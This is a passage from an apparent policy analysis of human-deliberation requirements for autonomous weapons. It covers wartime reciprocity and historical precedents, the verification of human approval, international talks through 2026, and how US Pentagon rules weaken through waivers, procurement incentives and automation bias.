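The law limits which restraints a state may drop when its opponent does. *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009) describes how parties to a conflict have been able to suspend some rules after a breach. But the Geneva Conventions require protection "in all circumstances" and formally rule out making it conditional on the other side's conduct, as the Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026) explains. A government could therefore suspend a five-second pause that it had imposed on itself, but not its duty to distinguish civilians from fighters. If its software could not tell them apart without human help, the pause would have to stay.

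A drafter could also write the limit so that it lapses only in the kind of combat where the enemy has dropped it. If the enemy stopped requiring human approval for its air-to-air missiles, the state could suspend its own deliberation requirement in air combat, where the enemy's change puts it at the greatest disadvantage, and still require officers to deliberate before they shell a village.

### How often enemies match each other

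Morrow tested whether enemies respond to one another. He scored how well each side followed the rules on subjects such as prisoners, bombing and gas, in wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion to the 1991 Gulf War. The two sides had the same score on a four-level scale in 54% of cases. If their behaviour were unrelated, only about a third would match.

Reciprocity doesn't explain all of that match, because armies tend to follow certain rules well and others badly whoever they are fighting. Compliance was best on chemical and biological weapons and worst on the treatment of civilians. The first result somewhat overstates the rule's effect, since Morrow counts a side as compliant if nobody reported that it used such weapons, even if it had none.

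Morrow attributes the differences between subjects largely to how much opportunity individuals have to break a rule. A government can lock up its poison gas, but it can't supervise every soldier who meets a civilian. A deliberation requirement could resemble either case. If each drone crew can switch off the approval step, some will do so when they are frightened or in a hurry, and the enemy will notice. If only a headquarters can unlock the automatic mode, the state decides whether to remove approval, and the enemy has fewer violations by individuals to interpret.

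Scharre and Lamberth conclude that an agreement's legal status makes almost no difference to whether states keep it. Morrow's *Order within anarchy* finds that compliance and reciprocity are both stronger when both enemies have ratified a treaty. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because Morrow thinks a treaty helps when each side can learn from a shared text what the other will treat as cheating. He doesn't think a signature restrains a government by itself.

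### Submarines, gas and lasers

Scharre and Lamberth write that successful arms control depends on whether a limit is desirable and feasible. A limit is desirable if states find the weapon more horrible than useful, and usefulness matters most. It is feasible if the line between what is allowed and what is forbidden is clear, states can obey the limit in practice and tell whether others do, and few states have to take part. They argue that once a war is under way, armies hold back because they fear reprisal rather than disapproval.

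The rules for submarines failed on almost all of these counts. A 1930 treaty and a 1936 protocol required a submarine to warn a merchant ship before attacking it and to provide for the crew's safety. But a submarine depends on surprise, is easy to destroy on the surface and has no room for another ship's crew. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered German submarines to follow the rules. Britain armed its merchant ships, which could also report a submarine's position by radio. Within weeks Germany allowed its captains to attack several kinds of merchant ship without warning. In December 1941 the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, without waiting to see what Japan's submarines would do.

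This is the most worrying precedent for a deliberation requirement, which also regulates how armies use a weapon they already have and, in a fast duel, makes the side that obeys it easier to kill. Opponents may also refuse to honour an exemption for defensive weapons. In the First World War, Britain said that the guns on its merchant ships were purely defensive, but secretly told the ships' captains to open fire on any submarine that was obviously pursuing them, even if it had not attacked. This gave German captains good reason to treat those ships as warships. An opponent would have similarly little reason to treat automatic weapons as defensive if they fired at anything that came near.

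Poison gas is the most encouraging precedent because the restraint lasted through a total war. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union and the US each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, but their armies made no significant use of it against one another. (Japan used gas against China, which had none, and Germany murdered people with gas in the Holocaust.) Each side expected retaliation and little benefit. In the First World War, armies had fired 66 million gas shells, but gas caused less than 1% of the deaths and had little effect on the outcome.

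The limit on gas was also simple. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies who cannot negotiate can still settle on a conspicuous line, which he called a focal point. "No gas" is such a line because it avoids the questions that "some gas" would raise about how much and against whom.

The same governments also tried to spare one another's cities from bombing, and failed. Their rules allowed attacks on military targets, many of which were in or near cities. On 24 August 1940 German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Germany began the Blitz, and each side believed it was answering the other. An autonomous weapon's strike on the wrong target would likewise be easy to mistake for a decision to stop supervising the weapon, whereas a gas attack would have been hard to mistake for a navigation error.

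The 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently shows that states can also accept a limit before a weapon is in use. Many armed forces could build such lasers, but Scharre and Lamberth report that none has fielded them. The ban is narrow, and armies give up very little by keeping it, because they may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. The ban also defines the forbidden weapon by its purpose, so new technology has not made the wording obsolete.

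Nobody has had much reason to break this ban, so its survival is weak evidence that a limit would last if it sacrificed more military effectiveness. But some deliberation requirements sacrifice almost as little. For example, a side that removed a five-second pause before shelling mobile guns might hit less than 1% more of them. T is then barely above R, and even a modest expected loss from accidents without the pause would make both sides prefer to keep it. In close air combat, T is far above R, so the submarine rules are a better guide than this ban.

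### Drafting a line that both sides can see

A rule that sets a minimum number of seconds for deliberation, exempts defence and lets commanders waive it is more like the bombing rules than "no gas". "No attack without a person's decision" is much simpler, but it doesn't guarantee that the person has time to think. A state may therefore have to choose between the rule that best protects deliberation in its own forces and the rule that an enemy can most easily copy.

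The treaties against landmines and cluster munitions show how a rule can stay simple and still allow exceptions. Each contains a promise never to use the weapon "under any circumstances" and puts the exceptions into the definition of the weapon. The definition of a cluster munition, for example, leaves out shells with fewer than ten submunitions if these also meet several other conditions. A drafter could likewise forbid attacks without human approval and define "attack" to exclude shooting down an incoming missile. The cluster munitions treaty has had limited success so far. No party to it has used the weapon, but Russia, which never joined, used it in Ukraine.

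Scharre and Lamberth also advise against writing technical details into limits on new weapons, because states seldom predict how a technology will develop. Five seconds is such a detail, and it might be too short once software has removed all the easy mistakes, or needlessly long if better displays let officers judge faster.

A shared limit is also harder to keep when more than two states are involved. Two rivals can restrain each other while both worry about a third. In 2001 the US announced that it would leave a treaty with Russia limiting missile defences, citing the threat from North Korea and Iran. Similarly, a state could stop requiring human approval because of one opponent, and another could treat this as a breach of the shared limit. AI is also far easier to acquire than long-range missiles, so more states can upset the arrangement.

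### If the opening battle decides the war

The repeated game assumes that the victim can still retaliate. Gas and blinding lasers were unlikely to end a war before the enemy could respond, but faster attacks might. If one side secretly removes human approval and destroys the other's fleet on the first morning, the other side can no longer carry out its threat to do the same next time.

In Morrow's model, a state that gains by breaking a rule has no reason to wait beyond the first day of fighting, since each day of compliance loses it part of the gain. If both sides comply at first, the side about to win is the most tempted to break the rule, because it need not fear retaliation. *Order within anarchy* reports that violations do tend to occur early in wars.

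The formula can include this risk. Let *q* be the chance that cheating wins the war before the victim can respond, and suppose that the winner goes on receiving T. Restraint then pays only if:

δ^*k* × (1 − *q*) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the earlier payoffs, even an infinitely patient state will cheat if *q* is above 50%. If δ is 0.9, it will cheat when *q* is above 44% if the other side responds after one period, or above 24% if the other side responds after four. Winning a war is probably worth more than T, which would lower these thresholds.

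The objection is therefore correct wherever a few seconds can decide a war. But *q* should count only the cheat's gain from removing human approval, not its gain from attacking first. Opening strikes mostly hit fixed targets that officers can approve in advance, so a surprise attack with human approval would do nearly as much damage as one without it. A victim whose rule exempts defence would also react just as fast as one with no rule.

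That leaves cases such as a missile exchange between two fleets that find each other at the same moment. Swarms hunting for scattered launchers could become another such case. A war could depend on one such engagement, but wars usually don't. In 2026, for example, fighting with Iran continued for months after the heavy strikes of the first day.

A state can lower *q* by ensuring that part of its force survives a first strike, for instance by dispersing it. It can also lower *k* by keeping an automatic mode ready, so that it can suspend its rule within minutes instead of after months of programming. The gas precedent supports keeping such a mode ready, since stockpiles on both sides made retaliation credible. However, Scharre and Lamberth suggest that mutual restraint in earlier wars might have been easier if armies had not possessed the forbidden weapons when fighting began. A state could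 also use an automatic mode kept for retaliation to strike first. To be sure that the mode works, the state has to test it and train crews to use it in peacetime, and its rival will see an army practising to fight without human approval.

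## What states have agreed on human control and whether it can be checked

Rivals can keep the same limit only if they know what it is and can tell when someone breaks it. As of December 2026, no international agreement sets a minimum time for a human decision or requires a person to approve each conventional strike. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that states agree the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, but that almost no binding standards exist specifically for them.

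| Text or statement | Legally binding? | Limits speed? | Requires a person's approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | No | No | No, it affirms responsibility |
| UN General Assembly resolutions (since 2023) | No | No | No, they mainly call for talks |
| Expert report under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (September 2026) | No | No | No, it affirms human judgment and control |
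| US–China statement on nuclear weapons (2024) | No | No | In effect yes, but only for nuclear weapons |
| Trump–Xi talks (November 2026) | No, and unwritten | No | Unclear |

### Votes and declarations

The US launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The endorsing states accept that they should use military AI within a responsible human chain of command, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A state with a fully automated kill chain could do all of this, provided a commander answered for the results. An early version also called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the final text of November 2023 does not.

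The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. In December 2024, 166 states voted in favour and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The US joined the opponents in 2025. In 2026, 163 states supported the resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These resolutions are not legally binding, and full compliance with them would not slow any engagement. They show that most governments want rules, but they offer little protection to a state that fears Russia will automate faster.

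### The Geneva talks

The more detailed negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which also bans blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. By September 2026, more than 70 states supported using the draft as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

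Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists four main parts of the draft's paragraph on human control. A responsible chain of command would oversee the weapon. Commanders would limit its scale, targets, area, operating time and number of engagements. Only a human could change its targets or mission. Someone would have to be able to deactivate it. A commander could do most of this before launch, much as Hammes recommends with "human-starts-the-loop", so these requirements would seldom slow an engagement.

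Another clause came closer to a per-target approval rule, because it called for human review, before a strike, of the military targets an AI system had identified. American and Russian diplomats got it removed on the last day. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a summary of the Washington Post's account for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that the UN had turned off its cameras and outside observers had left the room. The US and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The two countries also removed requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably.

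The US directive on autonomous weapons contains provisions similar to several that the US helped delete. American diplomats may have objected to letting other states interpret such provisions, or they may have expected the Pentagon to drop them. The White House ordered a new version of the directive in June, but it had not appeared by late September.

On 4 September, the experts adopted what remained of the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still calls it a sufficient foundation for negotiations, and the text affirms human judgment and control. But governments interpret those words differently. Shortly before the adoption, Turkey's delegate stated for the record that they create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to an automatic United Nations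 transcript of the session.

The treaty's members then held a review conference, which ended in the early hours of 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is a treaty supporter's account of the last night. A clear majority had earlier backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

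States have committed to developing rules by 2028, as Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports, but they have not decided whether those rules will be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Since Russia and the US can each veto the result, a government planning its forces for the next few years should not count on this process to produce a treaty that slows its opponents.

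### What Washington and Beijing have said

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the closest two major rivals have come to a shared approval rule, though it covers a decision that neither would want to automate. They did not specify how long a leader should think, or how far the leader may rely on an AI system's warning of an attack. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a commitment. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system for launching missiles, and a weaker state that was losing ground might want something similar.

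Donald Trump and Xi may have gone further in Shenzhen in November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks recorded this. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes an agreement about "major" military decisions and notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

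"Always" and "major" lead to very different rules. If a person had to approve every decision, neither navy could use its automatic guns against incoming missiles, which neither leader is likely to have intended. But if the agreement only requires a person to be "involved", a commander who switches on a weapon in the morning may comply with it all day. Morrow argued for treaties on the grounds that a shared text lets each side know what the other will regard as cheating. Washington and Beijing have no such text, so either could automate a great deal and sincerely deny having broken its word.

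### Why human approval is hard to verify

If states did write a rule that a person must approve every attack, each side would still have to find out whether the other was obeying it. A drone that waits for approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and the only difference may be a setting. A software update could remove the approval step from 10,000 drones overnight, and another could restore it before inspectors arrived.

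The experts' report avoids part of this problem by defining an autonomous weapon by what it can do. The definition covers any combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with lethal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The chair explained that a weapon's purpose and main function do not matter. An inspector who finds an automatic mode therefore doesn't have to prove that anyone uses it. But the report doesn't ban all such weapons, so the inspector still wouldn't know whether the state was breaking a rule about human approval.

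The definition is also hard to apply to a network. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes how one sensor may find a target, a separate program process the data, and a weapon elsewhere fire, with each part changing its role as circumstances change. It may not be possible to say in advance which parts make up the weapon. An inspector who takes apart the missile may find nothing automatic in it if the software that chose the target is on a server in another city.

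Even finding a forbidden weapon might not prove a violation. A December 2025 draft from the CCW expert group (CCW GGE, 2026) would have let states keep small numbers of weapons that cannot be used lawfully, for training and for developing countermeasures. An army needs to practise against automated attacks, but it could also use those weapons to prepare automated attacks of its own.

Judgment is the hardest thing to verify. An operator who studies a target for 20 seconds presses the same button as one whose mind wanders for 20 seconds. Even people who have every document can disagree about what the operator did. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), by Scharre, describes humans as "in the loop" in both Patriot shootdowns of 2003, although they did not understand what the system was doing. Hawley, who knows Patriot well, describes batteries in automatic mode, which by his own definition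 puts the human on the loop. If American specialists differ over an American weapon more than a decade later, a foreign inspector has little chance of settling such a question during a war.

### Records of each engagement

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep a record of every engagement, including what the operator saw and did. States could keep the records private but would give an outside body a code derived from them, which would later show whether anyone had altered the records.

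Such a code is called a hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel of a video gives a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the video from its hash. A state could combine the hashes of a day's records in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one hash covers them all. It could deposit that hash every evening. If one strike out of 1,000 were disputed, the state could hand over that strike's record and about ten hashes. The outside body could then confirm that the deposited hash covers the record without seeing the other 999 records.

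This would catch a government that rewrites a record after a scandal, but not one that falsifies the record before the evening deposit, or that has software press the button and logs the press as human. More frequent deposits would leave less time for forgery, but front-line units often can't transmit. A state could also leave out a strike, though that is risky if the enemy filmed it and can ask for the record matching that time and place.

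Inspectors need only a small sample of records to catch frequent cheating. If 2% of strikes had no human approval, and inspectors could recognise each such case from its record, checking 150 records at random would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they could recognise only one case in ten, because the other records showed a plausible approval click, the chance would fall to 26%. AI could check every record instead of a sample, and Rendall and colleagues mention monitoring arms control as one possible benefit of advanced AI. But both sides would have to trust the software.

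Approval times are better evidence that officers did not deliberate than that they did. Officers who approve hundreds of unfamiliar targets after one second each are almost certainly not deliberating, while those who take 20 seconds each may be. A state that expected inspectors to look at these times could make its software delay each approval.

### Inspections, demonstrations and hardware

After a suspicious strike, inspectors could examine the wreckage. A drone with no radio receiver and no fibre-optic cable could not have received an order in flight, so any human approval of its target must have come before launch. If the drone had a receiver, inspectors would learn only that someone could have approved the target during flight. The explosion may also destroy the drone's memory, and whoever controls the site may reach the wreckage before inspectors do.

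Inspectors would then need the attacker's records, which many governments would refuse to hand over. The Pentagon has not met even Congress's demand for its findings on the Minab strike, so it is unlikely to share more with an enemy, particularly if the records reveal how well its sensors work.

A demonstration is easier to arrange. A state could invite foreign officers to watch a test in which its drones fire only with approval, and let them see what the operators see. The visitors would learn that the approval mode exists and how long approval takes. They would learn more if they brought their own test cases, including some false targets, because an operator who approved an attack on one of these would not be judging well. But the hosts would presumably choose their best operators for the test, and could change the software afterward.

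The visitors could take a hash of the software and later compare it with hashes from randomly chosen drones. This would not reveal the source code, which matters because Turkey insisted that nothing in the experts' report requires states to share it. However, a drone running altered software could be programmed to report the old hash. Honest armies also update their drones often, and every update changes the hash, so a mismatch would not prove cheating.

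Hardware is harder to change overnight than software. Matthew Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021), from the Washington research centre CSET, focuses on how to find out whether a machine such as a drone contains AI and what functions the AI could control. States could apply this idea by building drones in which the targeting computer has no connection to the weapon's release and only a coded signal from the ground can trigger it. Inspectors could trace the wires and put seals on the casing.

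To cheat, the state would then have to open every drone. At an hour each, 200 technicians working ten hours a day would need five days to convert 10,000 drones. A rival might notice and get some warning, which a software switch doesn't give. But the state could leave the drones alone and connect a computer on the ground to the transmitter. The hardware can show that a signal came from outside the drone, but not that a person sent it.

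### Limits that show from outside

A state could instead agree to limits that its rivals can check, such as how many attack drones it keeps near a border or how far they can fly. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", so an obvious substitute is to count the weapons that carry it. Satellites can count large launchers and airfields, but small drones fit into ordinary trucks and warehouses, and a bigger battery can extend their range. Such limits reduce the damage an automated force could do at the start of a war, but they don't govern who approves a strike.

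The pace of an attack can sometimes show that people are not approving each target. Suppose a state declares that it has ten reviewers and that each decision takes at least 30 seconds. Those reviewers can approve at most 200 targets in ten minutes. If the enemy records 600 separate strikes in that time on vehicles that had only just moved into position, the state has broken the rule or lied about the number of reviewers. The state could answer that one approval covered a whole formation, so the rule would have to specify when that is allowed. The test would also miss a state that automates only a few decisive engagements.

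Violations of rules about what a weapon may hit leave better evidence. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing the rest to attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This would rule out attacking a bus that carries soldiers, which may be a lawful target for a while but may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon arrives. Wreckage usually shows whether a weapon hit a tank or a bus. It wouldn't show whether a hit on a bus was deliberate, but repeated hits would be hard to explain as accidents.

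This proposal would keep machines away from many of the targets for which human judgment is most valuable, and an enemy could check compliance without access to any code. It would not require deliberation, since a machine could still attack any number of tanks without human approval. Earlier drafts of the experts' text contained the limit to things that are military by nature, but it was gone by the summer of 2026.

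### Hotlines, encounters and circuit breakers

Some measures are useful even if neither side can verify that humans approve the other's use of force. The simplest is a hotline for reporting weapon malfunctions, so that the enemy doesn't mistake an accident for a change of policy. Axios reported in September 2026 that the US had announced a channel with China for AI incidents.

A hotline works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary after the US shot down a Chinese balloon. A flash war could also be over before anyone answers, unless one side's officers pause long enough for a short call. A state could falsely report a malfunction to avoid retaliation. A state making an honest report could support it with a record whose hash it had deposited before the call.

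States could also agree on how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave when they meet. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Scharre propose an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet naval agreement. Uncrewed boats might have to signal that nobody is aboard, stay 500 metres from other vessels and keep their weapons pointed away. Two boats approaching each other, each at 20 metres a second, would take 37 seconds to close from two kilometres to 500 metres, which gives their operators some time to intervene.

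Each side could check these rules with its own radar and cameras, because they cover what a boat does, not how it is controlled. Software might also follow a distance rule more consistently than a captain under pressure. An opponent could exploit that consistency by repeatedly driving its boats towards the limit to force the others to turn away. These rules are for peacetime and crises, and two navies already at war would have little reason to keep 500 metres apart.

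A circuit breaker is a limit inside the weapon system that stops it after a set number of shots, or after something unexpected happens, until a person lets it continue. The draft's limit on the number of engagements would work this way if the weapon then had to stop and wait. If a battery may fire ten times before someone must renew its permission, a software fault can cause at most ten bad shots before a person has to act. A five-second pause after every tenth shot adds an average of half a second per shot, compared with five seconds if the weapon paused for every shot.

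The limit has to apply to the whole force as well as to each weapon, because many drones with the same fault could each make one bad attack without exceeding its own limit. A commander could make each drone wait for a signal before attacking, but jamming could then stop the attack.

Decoys could use up the ten shots a battery is permitted to fire before the real missiles arrive. The operator of a defensive weapon should therefore be able to renew permission while it is still firing, perhaps at the seventh shot, so that it stops after the tenth only if nobody has renewed permission. At six seconds per shot, the three remaining shots give the operator about 18 seconds to notice that something is wrong.

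Two rivals could also promise that after a set number of exchanges across a border, such as three, their automatic weapons would stop returning fire until a senior officer on each side had decided what to do next. Each side would soon see whether the other had stopped. If one side kept firing, the other would have lost a few seconds or minutes, and it could let its defences keep shooting down incoming fire.

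## How a requirement can lose its force without being repealed

A rival would struggle to find out whether a state's officers really judge their targets, and the state's own legislature may know little more. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reported that, during the 2026 war with Iran, the leaders of the House committee that oversees the Pentagon did not clearly understand how the military was using AI. The committee's chairman, Mike Rogers, said he already had enough to do and wasn't looking for that kind of detail.

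A deliberation requirement that gets little scrutiny can weaken without any change to its text, and possibly without anyone breaking it. Lawyers read its definitions narrowly, officials waive it more often, and buyers choose equipment designed for quick approval. Reviewers then receive more recommendations than they can examine, until they approve each one with just a click.

The United States is the best publicly documented case, though it never had a full deliberation requirement. Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the American record since 2023 shows what happens to a loose rule. A stricter rule would be harder to reinterpret, but officials in a hurry would have more reason to try.

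### Definitions that stay put while decisions move

The directive exempts most semi-autonomous weapons from senior review, and these may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. As Tan points out, the Pentagon has never explained how narrowly such a group must be defined. An officer who studies the screen for a minute spends six seconds per target if the group is ten tanks on a road, but only 0.3 seconds if a lawyer accepts "the armoured vehicles in this valley" as a group and there are 200 of them. The officer still approves the attack in both cases, and the directive's text is unchanged.

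The directive leaves a larger gap because it covers only weapon systems. Software such as Maven finds possible targets, and people then assign ordinary missiles to strike them. The missile isn't autonomous, so the directive doesn't require senior review of the attack, even if software did most of the target selection. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the kill chain itself as a weapon system. The House committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". The dispute over definitions could therefore also end with a wider rule.

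For years, confusion made the directive stricter in practice than on paper. A former official whose office rewrote it recalls in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon thought it prohibited autonomous weapons, and people who believed that were unlikely to propose one. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review, so either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it or officials had waived the review.

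In June 2026 a defence official was still claiming that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive contains no such requirement. The Pentagon ought to correct the mistake, but some officers may be asking for human approval only because they believe the directive requires it.

### A board that can waive requirements

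On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI usually means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

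Hegseth mainly meant speed in buying, installing and updating software, not in making decisions during an engagement. But he also wanted to remove whatever slowed testing and certification, and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

Hegseth ordered the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive non-statutory requirements. Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, not a statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive it. That reading isn't certain, because the directive has its own waiver procedure, which belongs to the Deputy Secretary, and Hegseth's strategy never mentions the directive. Michael is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. If the plain reading is right, the board he was ordered to set up can waive that approval.

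No waiver of the directive has become public. That is weak evidence that none exists, because the law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress, but not the public, about waivers.

Waivers tend to become routine when refusing one takes more effort than granting it. Under the January strategy, an official who denies the Pentagon's AI office access to data must justify the denial to Michael within seven days, but one who grants access doesn't have to explain why. Hegseth's November guidance on counter-drone weapons creates the same imbalance.

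The administration has shown that it can limit exceptions to its rules. Under the national security memorandum on AI that Donald Trump signed in June 2026, agencies must end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with administration policy, including the policy that a supplier may not block the military's use of AI. An exception can last no more than a year, and the agency's head must personally report it to the White House in writing within 30 days. The same conditions would suit waivers of a deliberation requirement, but the January strategy sets none of them for the board.

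The June memorandum ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, due in early September. No new version seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 text apparently still applies. Trump did, however, rescind Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its attached guidance, which had barred agencies from removing people from decisions critical to the use of nuclear weapons.

Until now, officials could keep the directive by leaving it alone. The memorandum requires yearly reviews, which will give the directive's opponents a regular chance to loosen it and its supporters a chance to close gaps such as the one around Maven. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that innovation can make such a policy outdated within six months.

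The people conducting these reviews will mostly be insiders. Nguyen and Horowitz note in an assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations that the memorandum places accountability for military AI within the chain of command rather than with external regulators. The officials best placed to notice that a rule is losing its force are also under orders to move faster.

### What buyers reward

Under the January strategy, a primary criterion for buying AI models is whether the military can have the latest version within 30 days of its public release. Testers who need 12 weeks to find out how a model behaves in a targeting system cannot finish in that time, and the supplier may have replaced the version before they do. The criterion makes no exception for targeting, though the damage may be small because most of these models will do office work or planning rather than control weapons.

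Hegseth also ordered monthly reports on how quickly the main projects deploy their software, and said that exercises without meaningful use of AI could have their funding reviewed. The public text of the strategy includes no measure of mistaken strikes or of how often people reject the software's recommendations. A manager who added a 30-second pause would therefore look worse in the reports, even if the pause prevented mistakes.

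Limits set by suppliers can also restrain how an army uses AI. After Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to agree on such limits, Anthropic lost its place as a supplier. Hegseth had already ordered that within 180 days all contracts for AI services should permit "any lawful use". The law still applies, but it sets no minimum time for an officer to deliberate.

Independent testing is shrinking as well. The Arms Control Association reports that this year's Pentagon budget request would cut by two-thirds the office that tests weapons under realistic conditions. The Senate's draft defence bill would have the same office check that autonomous weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts.

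In September 2026 Hegseth announced a new military headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes it as a response to a purchasing system that cannot keep pace with technology. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin operating by 1 October. A new unified command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation.

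The new command could strengthen or weaken human judgment. Drone crews from different services could get common training and one doctrine for approving targets, and Congress would have one commander to question. But the command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons quickly, and its leaders will presumably want to show that they have done so.

Hegseth named the project to create the command after the Battle of Agincourt, where English longbows defeated a larger French army in 1415, though Vincent points out that France went on to win the war.

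### From judgment to a click

The Pentagon's AI chief stated in a June 2026 court declaration that a version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven that sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours. That is about one target every three minutes. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), which quotes the declaration, also reports that the 1,000 targets on the war's first day were ten times as many as the military could have processed before Maven.

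Suppose an adequate check takes ten minutes. Checking 100 targets then takes about 17 hours, which two people can do in a day. Checking 1,000 in a day takes about 20 people. If the army still has only two reviewers, each target gets one minute. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed the Iranian targets or for how long, so outsiders can't tell whether each target got enough time.

Software also removes delays that nobody had designed as safeguards. Cameron Stanley, the same AI chief, said in a video quoted by KTVZ that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems, and that Maven now does this in one. Much of that work was a waste of time, but each transfer gave someone another chance to notice a mistake, such as a playground at a supposed barracks. An army that saves this time should use some of it for a deliberate check.

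Even a reviewer who has enough time may not use it well. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the computer didn't flag it. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which 80 students performed a simulated flying task while watching gauges. Half of them also had a computer that flagged problems and recommended responses. The computer was usually right but sometimes failed, and all the students knew the gauges were always accurate.

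Students who relied on a computer noticed 59% of the problems it failed to point out, while students without one noticed 97% of the same problems. When the computer gave wrong advice, most responses followed it, even though the gauges contradicted it. Students in a simulator have less at stake than officers, but airline pilots made the same kinds of mistakes in a related study.

Training helps, though a small amount may not. In a 2024 study, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI or a human analyst. The people who knew least about AI were slightly too suspicious of it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. If officers behave the same way, a one-day course could leave them more trusting of AI than no course would.

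Israel's use of a targeting system called Lavender in Gaza suggests how a requirement for human approval can lose its force in war. According to Just Security's summary of the reporting, operators often treated the software's recommendations as if they were human decisions. The magazine +972, which broke the story in 2024, quoted an intelligence officer who spent about 20 seconds on each target and felt he added only a stamp of approval. Israel's military disputes this account and says its analysts examine targets independently. If the officer's description is accurate, he would have satisfied a rule requiring human approval, and he spent about four times the five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants.

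His behaviour may also have looked good on paper. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and is right about 990. One reviewer approves them all, while another examines each target, catches half of the software's mistakes and wrongly rejects 1% of the real targets.

| | Approves everything | Examines each target |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets approved | 10 | 5 |
| Real targets rejected | 0 | 10 |
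| Total wrong decisions | 10 | 15 |

A superior who counts wrong decisions will prefer the reviewer who does no reviewing. If each strike on a wrong target kills ten civilians, the careful reviewer has missed ten targets but saved 50 lives. The superior sees this only if somebody investigates what the strikes hit.

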